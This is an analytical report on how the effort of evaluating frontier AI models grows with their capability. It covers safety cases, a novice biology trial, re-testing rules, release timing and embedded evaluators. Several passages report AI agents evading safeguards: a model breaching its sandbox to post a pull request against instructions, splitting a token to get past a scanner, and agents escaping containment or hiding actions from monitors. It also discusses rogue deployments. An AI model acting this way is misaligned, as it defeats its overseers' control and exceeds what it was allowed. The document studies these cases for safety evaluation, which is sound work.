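Evaluation awareness fits neither pattern. On OpenAI's replayed work, the rate rose 3.4-fold from Sol to Astra with the same method. Discarding the affected runs means Astra needs about 11% more runs. Another 3.4-fold rise would raise that to about 49%, and one more would leave no usable runs. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the rate can't keep rising at that speed. But if the extra effort starts small and then reaches a point where no number of runs is enough, a growth exponent can't describe it, and testers would need a different method before then.

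## How danger thresholds change what must be tested

Longer tasks, extra trials and discarded runs gradually increase the effort of evaluation. The effort can also jump when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, because its developer then needs a different kind of evidence to justify releasing it. A short test is enough to show that a model can't explain the basic steps of making a pathogen. If the next model can explain them, the developer has to show that safeguards prevent misuse or that the explanations give people little practical help, both of which are much harder to test.

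A growth exponent describes such a jump poorly because its value depends on the interval measured. Suppose the short test costs $100,000 and the evidence that replaces it costs $3 million. If capability doubles between the two models, the exponent over that interval is 4.9. If capability grows 1,000-fold with only one such jump, the exponent over the whole period is 0.49. In the long run, the cost depends on how often models reach a new threshold and how much each threshold adds.

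### Ruling a danger out

AI companies define these thresholds in frontier safety policies, which set out how they will keep the risks of their most capable models acceptable. METR introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies typically plan to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after it.

A rule-out evaluation is a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that no further safety argument is needed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how such an argument works:

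1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out any of those plans.
3. The developer trains the model further on the proxy tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and it still fails.
4. The developer argues that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it.

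Ruling out a danger can take little effort because a plan needs all its essential steps. If a plan has ten steps and the attacker needs help with one of them, a model that fails at that step can't make the plan work. But a model that succeeds at all ten steps separately may still be of little use to someone trying to carry out the whole plan. Testing the steps separately can therefore rule out the danger from a weak model, but may not show whether a strong one is dangerous. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, generally expects state-of-the-art methods but leaves room for simpler tests like these if they can conclusively rule out a risk.

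The red team's list is the weak point. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a red team will find the best scaffold for a given task, so the developer has to either argue that real attackers won't do much better or keep watching for improvements and reassess the model when they appear.

Ruling out that a model has reached a threshold also takes more work as the model gets closer to it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers about ten kinds of biology test, including expert red-teaming, virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Even with these tests, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, so it released the model with the safeguards for that level.

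### Arguments for a model that could do harm

A developer that can't rule out a danger needs a fuller safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a safety case for AI can use, and expect developers to rely on them roughly in sequence as models become more powerful.

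| Argument | The developer's claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Failures on proxy tasks |
| Control | It couldn't do so with the safeguards in place | Failed attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it won't | Good behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | Proof that the advisers are reliable and honest |

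A control argument needs a red team that attacks the safeguards about as well as real attackers would. The team has to attack again whenever the safeguards change, and also when the model improves, because a stronger model may get past safeguards that stopped a weaker one. To support a claim that safeguards fail very rarely, testers also need thousands or millions of trials.

Trustworthiness is even harder to show. Users may collectively put more effort into jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) than the testers did, and testing may never include the rare inputs that cause terrible behaviour. Clymer and colleagues think some of these arguments will need fundamental research advances, so more money alone may not produce the evidence. Deferring to AI advisers on whether a system is safe could eventually save human labour, but the developer would first have to show that the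 advisers are trustworthy.

This sequence was a prediction made without cost estimates, and in practice developers combine the arguments. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic makes a control argument based on internal monitoring and security controls, and a trustworthiness argument that the model has no dangerous goals. Both depend partly on an inability argument, because Anthropic had to judge that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If later models become better at deception, that judgement will need new support even if their goals are just as good.

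Anthropic called the alignment risk "very low but not negligible". By September 2026 it had raised its assessment to low in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cyber evaluations. The argument that a model is trustworthy can therefore weaken after release because of behaviour that nobody tested for.

Developers may also need such arguments before a model is finished. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment but say their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI followed with a proposal on safety cases for training. If developers had to make a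 safety case at several points in training, they would need much of the expensive evidence more than once per model.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

Some of the most expensive evidence comes from watching people work with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

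The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

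The other results suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

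The models helped novices less than their better-than-expert scores on biology benchmarks might suggest. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Benchmarks are cheaper than the trial, but alone they would probably have overstated the danger from novices.

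At the average attendance of 37 sessions, the participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, nine times as long as the human baselines for the first version of METR's suite took. The trial was still too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With a base rate of 6.6%, a trial needs about 350 people per group, by the standard formula, for the same chance of detecting a doubling. A harder and more realistic task needs even more participants, because fewer people finish it.

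The trial also took too long to inform a decision about the models in it. It began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. If time horizons double every four months, they grew almost fourfold between the trial's start and its publication, though this is only a rough guide to progress in biology. Hong and colleagues caution that newer, specialised systems make fewer errors in sequence analysis, where the models in their trial often failed, and they advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

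### How Anthropic judges its present models

The trial provides little evidence about how much a model could help experts, which is now the harder question for Anthropic. Its policy has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes CB-1 as likely crossed and many of the concrete evaluations as saturated.

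Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 after several automated and human-run evaluations.

In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's CB-2 assessment depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The assessment is meant to determine whether a model can replace or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers, which other experts are best placed to judge. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May. The shift towards human work fits the idea that evaluation effort rises in steps, but one company's tests for one danger are weak evidence for a general rule.

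Where a threshold is set also affects how much testing is needed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under Anthropic's revised policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But if the new wording describes a more demanding ability, a model can become more dangerous before it crosses the threshold, and the developer can rely for longer on the argument that it hasn't.

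### Why effort might stop rising

One reason for optimism is that the list of dangers is short. The EU Code specifies four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

If each danger needed at most $3 million worth of evidence, all four would cost at most $12 million however capable models became.

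But a danger can have more than one threshold, so the number of questions about each danger can grow even if the number of dangers is nearly fixed. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web copy, asks developers to define risk levels for the four specified risks, including at least one level their model has not reached. When a model reaches the highest level, the developer has to define another and find a way to test for it, much as Anthropic now tests for CB-2 after treating its models as having reached CB-1. Developers also have to look for dangers beyond these four.

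A developer can also assume its model has crossed a threshold and skip the measurement. OpenAI took this precaution for biology when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though new models in general could pose a "high" risk. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic expected to treat the models after Claude Opus 4.5 as ASL-4 for autonomy in practice.

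This precaution makes sense when the measurement is slow and the safeguards already exist. A developer that applies them anyway has little reason to wait eight months for a trial like Hong and colleagues'. It can skip the capability test, but it still has to test whether the safeguards work to support its control argument. The safeguards may also block legitimate biologists, a burden that the evaluation budget doesn't include. The precaution doesn't help when a threshold has no adequate safeguards, because assuming that the model had crossed that threshold would mean not releasing it.

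### Testing only what changed

Most new versions of a model differ only slightly from an earlier one, so a developer can reuse much of the old evidence. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 Pro mostly from the results for GPT-5.5 and ran separate tests only where it judged the Pro setting could materially affect the risk.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to models weaker than its best one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 argues that risk is low partly because the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. It also compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. Anthropic still tested Opus 4.8, Sonnet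 5 and Opus 5, but it had already answered some of the hardest questions by thoroughly evaluating the strongest model.

The EU Code turns this practice into rules. Developers carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but they needn't repeat parts of earlier assessments that still apply. In between, they can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose in advance. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

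1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, although the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its model report every six months. A new frontier model will usually score too high to qualify, so these exemptions mainly apply to smaller models and modest updates.

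For a full evaluation, the Code calls for adequate staff, engineering support and enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, though each covered only some of the questions in a full assessment. The 20 days don't depend on capability, so the exponent for calendar time would be 0. Computing and staff have to be adequate for the model, so they can grow with capability without a change to the rules.

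The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

### How small changes add up

The main risk of partial re-testing is that many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a full evaluation. Suppose a developer updates a model every month, each update makes it 5% more capable, and the developer must run a full evaluation only when capability has risen by at least 15%. If the developer compares each version with the one before, it never has to run a full evaluation, even though the model is 3.2 times as capable after two years. If it compares each version with the last one it fully evaluated, it must run a full evaluation every third update, because three increases of 5% compound to 15.8%.

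Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used the second kind of comparison. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective compute (a measure of training that also counts better methods) of the last model to undergo one, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. This prevented indefinite drift, but horizons that double every four months still grow 2.8-fold in six months. The version adopted in February 2026 leaves more to Anthropic's judgement, because it requires the company to discuss how a new model affects its previous risk report only if the model is "significantly more capable".

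The EU Code is less clear about drift. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. But a model that qualifies as similarly safe can complete that assessment with some parts reduced, and the Code doesn't clearly bar it from becoming the reference for the next model. A strict reading of the safety margin would limit such a chain. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment, and horizons could nearly triple again in that time.

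Capability scores can also miss how changes combine. Suppose a harmful plan has two difficult steps. An update enables a model to do the first, and a tool added a month later enables it to do the second. If evaluators test the update without the tool, and the tool with the old version of the model, the model will fail one step in each test. They would have to test the updated model with the tool to find that it can do both.

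A model can become more capable without further training, as AISI found when it raised the token budget in its hacking tests. Under the Code, the reasons to update a model's report include new uses, serious incidents, better evaluation methods, and material changes in the model's capabilities through extra computing or new tools. Developers therefore have to keep checking whether old evidence still applies.

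Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would limit both how far models could drift between full evaluations and how many full evaluations were needed. If a developer ran a full evaluation each time capability doubled, and capability doubled every four months, it would run three a year whether it released five versions or fifty. Each evaluation would still take more effort than the last if it needed longer tasks or harder questions.

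## What each answer means for releasing models step by step

Testers can keep up with the rising effort of evaluation if their funding, computing power and staff grow at the same rate. Public figures for all three are scarce, so it is hard to tell how fast they have grown.

### Money, people and computing

UK AISI lists £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to large public computing resources. METR is much smaller. According to Business Standard, it had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 when Business Insider reported on it. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to pay 35 people the top advertised salary for four years. This fits its chief executive's view that METR is short of researchers rather than money.

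Two years earlier, RAND (2024), a policy research institute, announced that it would share about $38 million with METR for Project Canary, which was to develop tests and evaluate each new generation of frontier models before release. The two sums can't be used to calculate a yearly growth rate, because they cover different groups and neither announcement specifies how long the money will last.

Developers probably spend the most on evaluation, but their system cards describe tests without giving a total cost. Spending on commercial testing is better documented. LMArena (2026) runs a public site where people compare models' answers, and sells evaluations to developers and other companies. By December 2025, less than four months after the product launched, its sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million. These evaluations measure how well models serve users, and provide little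 evidence about whether the models are dangerous.

Less than a year after the first reasoning models appeared, Cottier estimated in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, but he didn't break the figure down. If it means $5 million, that is 5% to 10% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training one frontier model. AISI's yearly budget, roughly $86 million, would pay for about one such training run. These comparisons are loose because AISI's budget also pays for research and the newest models may cost far more to train.

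Computing for evaluation can probably grow faster than staff, because skilled evaluators take years to train. A tester with money can buy ten times as many tokens next month, and software that manages 1,000 runs can manage 10,000 with little extra labour. Developers can also give testers free tokens; METR, for example, accepts no money from AI companies but uses a significant number of free tokens from them.

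Testers can sometimes use computing power instead of staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft risk report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and told it to look for anything the draft misrepresented or left out. The review took 24 minutes and called the draft largely faithful, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record. METR's human reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. The automated review was far faster, but a Claude model was judging its own developer's claims about Claude models, so the review can't replace an independent one.

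### How long a release has to wait

A simple model shows how these growth rates affect releases. Suppose the effort needed for an adequate evaluation grows by a factor of g each year, and testers' capacity by a factor of r. If an evaluation takes T₀ weeks now, then after t years it takes

T = T₀ × (g/r)^t

If time horizon is the measure of capability and grows eightfold a year, g is 8 raised to the growth exponent. For illustration, the table assumes that an evaluation takes six weeks now and that capacity triples each year.

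| Growth exponent | Yearly growth in required effort (g) | Testing time after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8-fold | 16 weeks | 43 weeks |
| 0.67 | 4-fold | 8 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 0.53 | 3-fold | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 0 | none | 2 weeks | under 1 week |

Testing time stays constant at an exponent of 0.53 if testing capacity triples each year, 0.33 if it doubles and 0.20 if it grows by half. Even a modest exponent can therefore slow releases if testers can't expand their capacity.

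Capacity also has several parts, and the slowest one determines how long the evaluation takes. Suppose computing needs and available computing both grow fivefold in a year, while the human work grows fourfold and staff only 1.5-fold. The computing part still takes six weeks, but the human part rises from six weeks to 16. The result is the same as in the first row of the table, although no component grew in proportion to capability.

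OpenAI's recent releases show roughly how much time there is to evaluate a model before the next step. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. That is four steps in 30 weeks, or one every 7.5 weeks on average. The last step took about ten weeks, counting from 26 June, the date of METR's summary of its Sol tests, and included a delay for safeguards. A six-week evaluation fits into the average interval, but with 16-week evaluations OpenAI could have completed only about two steps in those 30 weeks.

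A developer can save time by starting to test a model before it is finished. Testing two models at once doesn't raise the number that testers can evaluate in a year, because each gets only part of their capacity. Fixes make the schedule tighter. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a fix means repeating half of a six-week evaluation, the total is nine weeks, longer than OpenAI's average interval.

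Governments may also allow only a fixed time for testing. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 has developers give federal agencies up to 30 days of early access to test cyber capabilities, according to Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises donors. If the effort needed grew eightfold in a year and the agencies' capacity grew threefold, testing that takes the full 30 days now would take 80 days a year later.

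### What each growth rate would require

If evaluation effort has to grow in proportion to capability, a developer can respond in three ways. One is to release less often. Horizons double about every 17 weeks, so a 16-week evaluation would still allow one full evaluation per doubling, with lighter tests for the versions in between. A year later, a full evaluation would take 43 weeks, too long to complete within one doubling.

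The developer can also spend more on evaluation. To keep testing at six weeks, testing capacity would have to grow eightfold a year. If the cost of testing grew as fast, and the total cost of developing a model grew 3.5-fold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, testing's share of the total would rise 2.3-fold a year. A share of 1% would become 12% after three years. Developers might accept that, but there may not yet be enough people qualified to do the work. After evaluating GPT-5 in 2025, METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take "considerable work".

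The remaining choice is to accept weaker evidence. If testing stayed at six weeks and capacity tripled each year, the developer could do 38% of the necessary work after one year and 14% after two. If it cut the number of trials in proportion, 3,000 planned trials would fall to 1,125 and then to about 420. The lowest failure rate it could rule out would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 375 and then 1 in 140. This is the easiest choice to make without anyone noticing, because the developer can publish the same list of tests and release on the same date.

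An exponent of 0.15 to 0.3, like that of human effort in chip verification, would be much easier to manage. Effort would grow 1.4- to 1.9-fold a year, more slowly than the cost of development, so evaluation's share of that cost would fall. Stepwise release could continue at its present pace if the budget kept growing. But an organisation of 35 people whose work grew at those rates would need 48 to 65 people after a year and about 90 to 230 after three. Even that growth would be hard for METR to achieve.

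If evaluation effort stays fixed, testing soon stops limiting the pace of release, which would then depend on how long it takes to train models and build safeguards. Testing would still take at least a week, since METR already needs one to two weeks just to run and check its existing tasks. Developers could use the spare testing capacity for more trials or new questions.

### Learning from use

Developers can gather some of this evidence after release through iterative deployment, although everything above assumes that it has to exist beforehand. Users bring real tasks, so nobody has to write them, and a model that treats these tasks as real is correct. Tests are a less reliable guide to real use. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that they are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, because tools and interacting agents add sources of variation.

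The most detailed example comes from inside a developer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw it do things that the existing evaluations had not captured:

- Its instructions for one coding contest were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's own instructions asked for a pull request, a public proposal to change shared code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and posted one. Earlier models had given up at this point.
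- On another problem, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It openly described this as a way around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it, because steps that look acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. It then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the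 account in July 2026.

This is good evidence that use can reveal faults that tests miss. Both examples involved persistence over a long period, which a short test would probably have missed. OpenAI also found that improving on tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, so a period of limited use can improve the next evaluation. However, the account gives no failure rates, and OpenAI, which wrote it, has a commercial interest in releasing models this way.

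Limited use didn't replace testing in this case either. OpenAI learned from it which further evaluation to do, and needed new tests, a repaired model and a better monitor before it restored access. This supports a moderate case for iterative deployment, in which developers don't have to think of every question in advance, but it doesn't show that they can do less evaluation in total.

The release of GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber capability, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level. The additional evidence described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)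 includes a score of 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones, and experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system.

OpenAI planned to give most users a version that restricted advanced cyber work. According to Fortune (2026), the small group of testers with full cyber access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI would monitor the model's performance. The company accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and planned to adjust them with experience. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users, and that chief executive Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. Such commercial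 pressure can cut a limited release short before it has produced much evidence.

### What use reveals too late

People can learn about a failure from use only after it happens. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million uses, and monitoring detects half of these failures. On average, the model will have failed twice by the time monitoring detects one, however rare the failures are.

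Limiting access reduces the damage a model does before its developer withdraws it. With a billion uses a day, this model fails about 1,000 times a day, so even a one-day delay in withdrawing it does a lot of damage. With 100,000 uses a day, it fails about once every ten days. But limited access also slows the collection of evidence. By the rule of three, it takes 3 million uses without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. At 100,000 uses a day, that takes 30 days, or 60 if the monitor misses half of the failures. Sixty days is longer than OpenAI's average interval between releases, so a developer that relied on limited release for this evidence would often have its next model ready before the evidence was complete.

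Some failures are also too harmful for anyone to learn from in this way. OpenAI could withdraw its long-running model from internal use, but not what the model had published. The company quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the idea there. The idea was only a better way to train a small model, so nobody was hurt, but instructions for a weapon or a working attack on common software would spread just as easily.

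Early users can also be unrepresentative. Astra's testers were organisations that defend computer systems, so OpenAI could learn from their use whether the model oversteps its instructions and how often the safeguards block honest work, but little about what criminals might do with the same access. A developer still has to rely on red teams to test for misuse before it opens access to everyone.

Early use also doesn't show what a model could do with a large budget. Cottier points out that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. An attack that costs $10,000 in tokens at release might therefore cost between $11 and $1,100 a year later. Few early users would try it at $10,000, so months of monitoring could show no sign of it. An expensive test before release could reveal it while there was still time to prepare.

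Monitors can fail too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a review earlier that year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. METR found a similar problem at Anthropic, where one of its researchers, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so a current model that reasons in readable text would find this much harder.

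A monitor also protects only the systems it covers. OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had in July 2026 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which implies that those safeguards did not cover the evaluation where the attack began. After the incident, the company reviewed its models' past activity more widely, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

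Chip makers also learn from finished products. Most projects need at least one respin, in which the chip is corrected and manufactured again. The loss is mainly money and months, because engineers usually find the fault in a laboratory before customers have the chip. Correcting a hosted AI model can be much cheaper, since the developer can restore the previous version without manufacturing anything. But an AI agent can publish material or attack another company even when it is only used internally, which a faulty chip on a test bench can't do, so the developer needs some assurance before the first limited use. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't withdraw it, because anyone may keep a copy.

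### What held releases up in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of what limits the pace in practice.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What it changed or found |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to the long-running model | Until several weeks before 20 July | New tests, further training and a monitor for whole runs |
| Some frontier training, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
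| A large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter safety and security rules for the training environment |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Protection against misuse and unauthorised actions |
| Training and internal use of frontier models, after a model reached the internet | 11 days, to 1 October | Patches, tighter networks and better monitoring |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

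Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the last of these delays in September. In that case the tests had shown that the model wasn't good enough. Most of the other delays were also for repairs, as OpenAI knew what was wrong and needed time to build safeguards or secure its systems. Astra's delay was partly for testing, since OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the critical level to concluding that the model had reached it. In these cases, repairs and safeguards delayed OpenAI more than evaluation did.

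But a shortage of testing doesn't always cause a delay. A developer can give testers a few days and release on schedule, and the testers then report that they could conclude little, as happened with Apollo's three days of tests on Astra. Counting pauses therefore understates how often evaluation is the constraint. The record of pauses also comes mostly from one company, which has disclosed more about them than many others.

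The 11-day pause in September shows how computing can speed up evaluation. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and wrongly configured services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before resuming training with internet access blocked. It found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Human specialists would probably have needed much longer to try as many attacks. The result is also a reason for caution about the pace, because the agents were capable enough to break the containment they were testing.

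### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators can examine a model during training and internal use, so they don't have to do all of the evaluation between the model's completion and its release. This shortens the wait before release somewhat, but it barely reduces the total amount of evaluation work.

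Outside evaluation also takes a lot of people. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October. That is about a sixth of METR's staff, which numbered about 35 when Business Insider counted. In September, six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If each took in a team of six, they would need 36 people. Shorter investigations need specialists too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face.

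*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. At its average pace, OpenAI would release about two new models during Apollo's four months.

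These evaluators are limited as much by their access as by their numbers. At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. OpenAI's terms are tighter. thezvi points out that OpenAI's assessors have no access to Slack and can speak only to certain staff, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He considers the projects valuable, but says their access falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed agree that this is a retreat.

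Two of the three believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they violated its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason, staff may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators, and evaluators would then take longer to learn the same things.

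Publication has been another point of dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. The companies fear that findings could reveal trade secrets, but readers may need the same information to judge a model's risk, and more money or computing wouldn't resolve that conflict.

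METR would prefer to assess a whole company regularly than to assess each public release separately. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Regular assessments don't become more frequent when a developer releases models more often, and they also cover models that never reach the public. But the results take time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks to 16 March and was published nine weeks later, on 19 May. If horizons double every four months, they grew by about 44% in those nine weeks.

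METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so companies could rely on its conclusion for only a short time.
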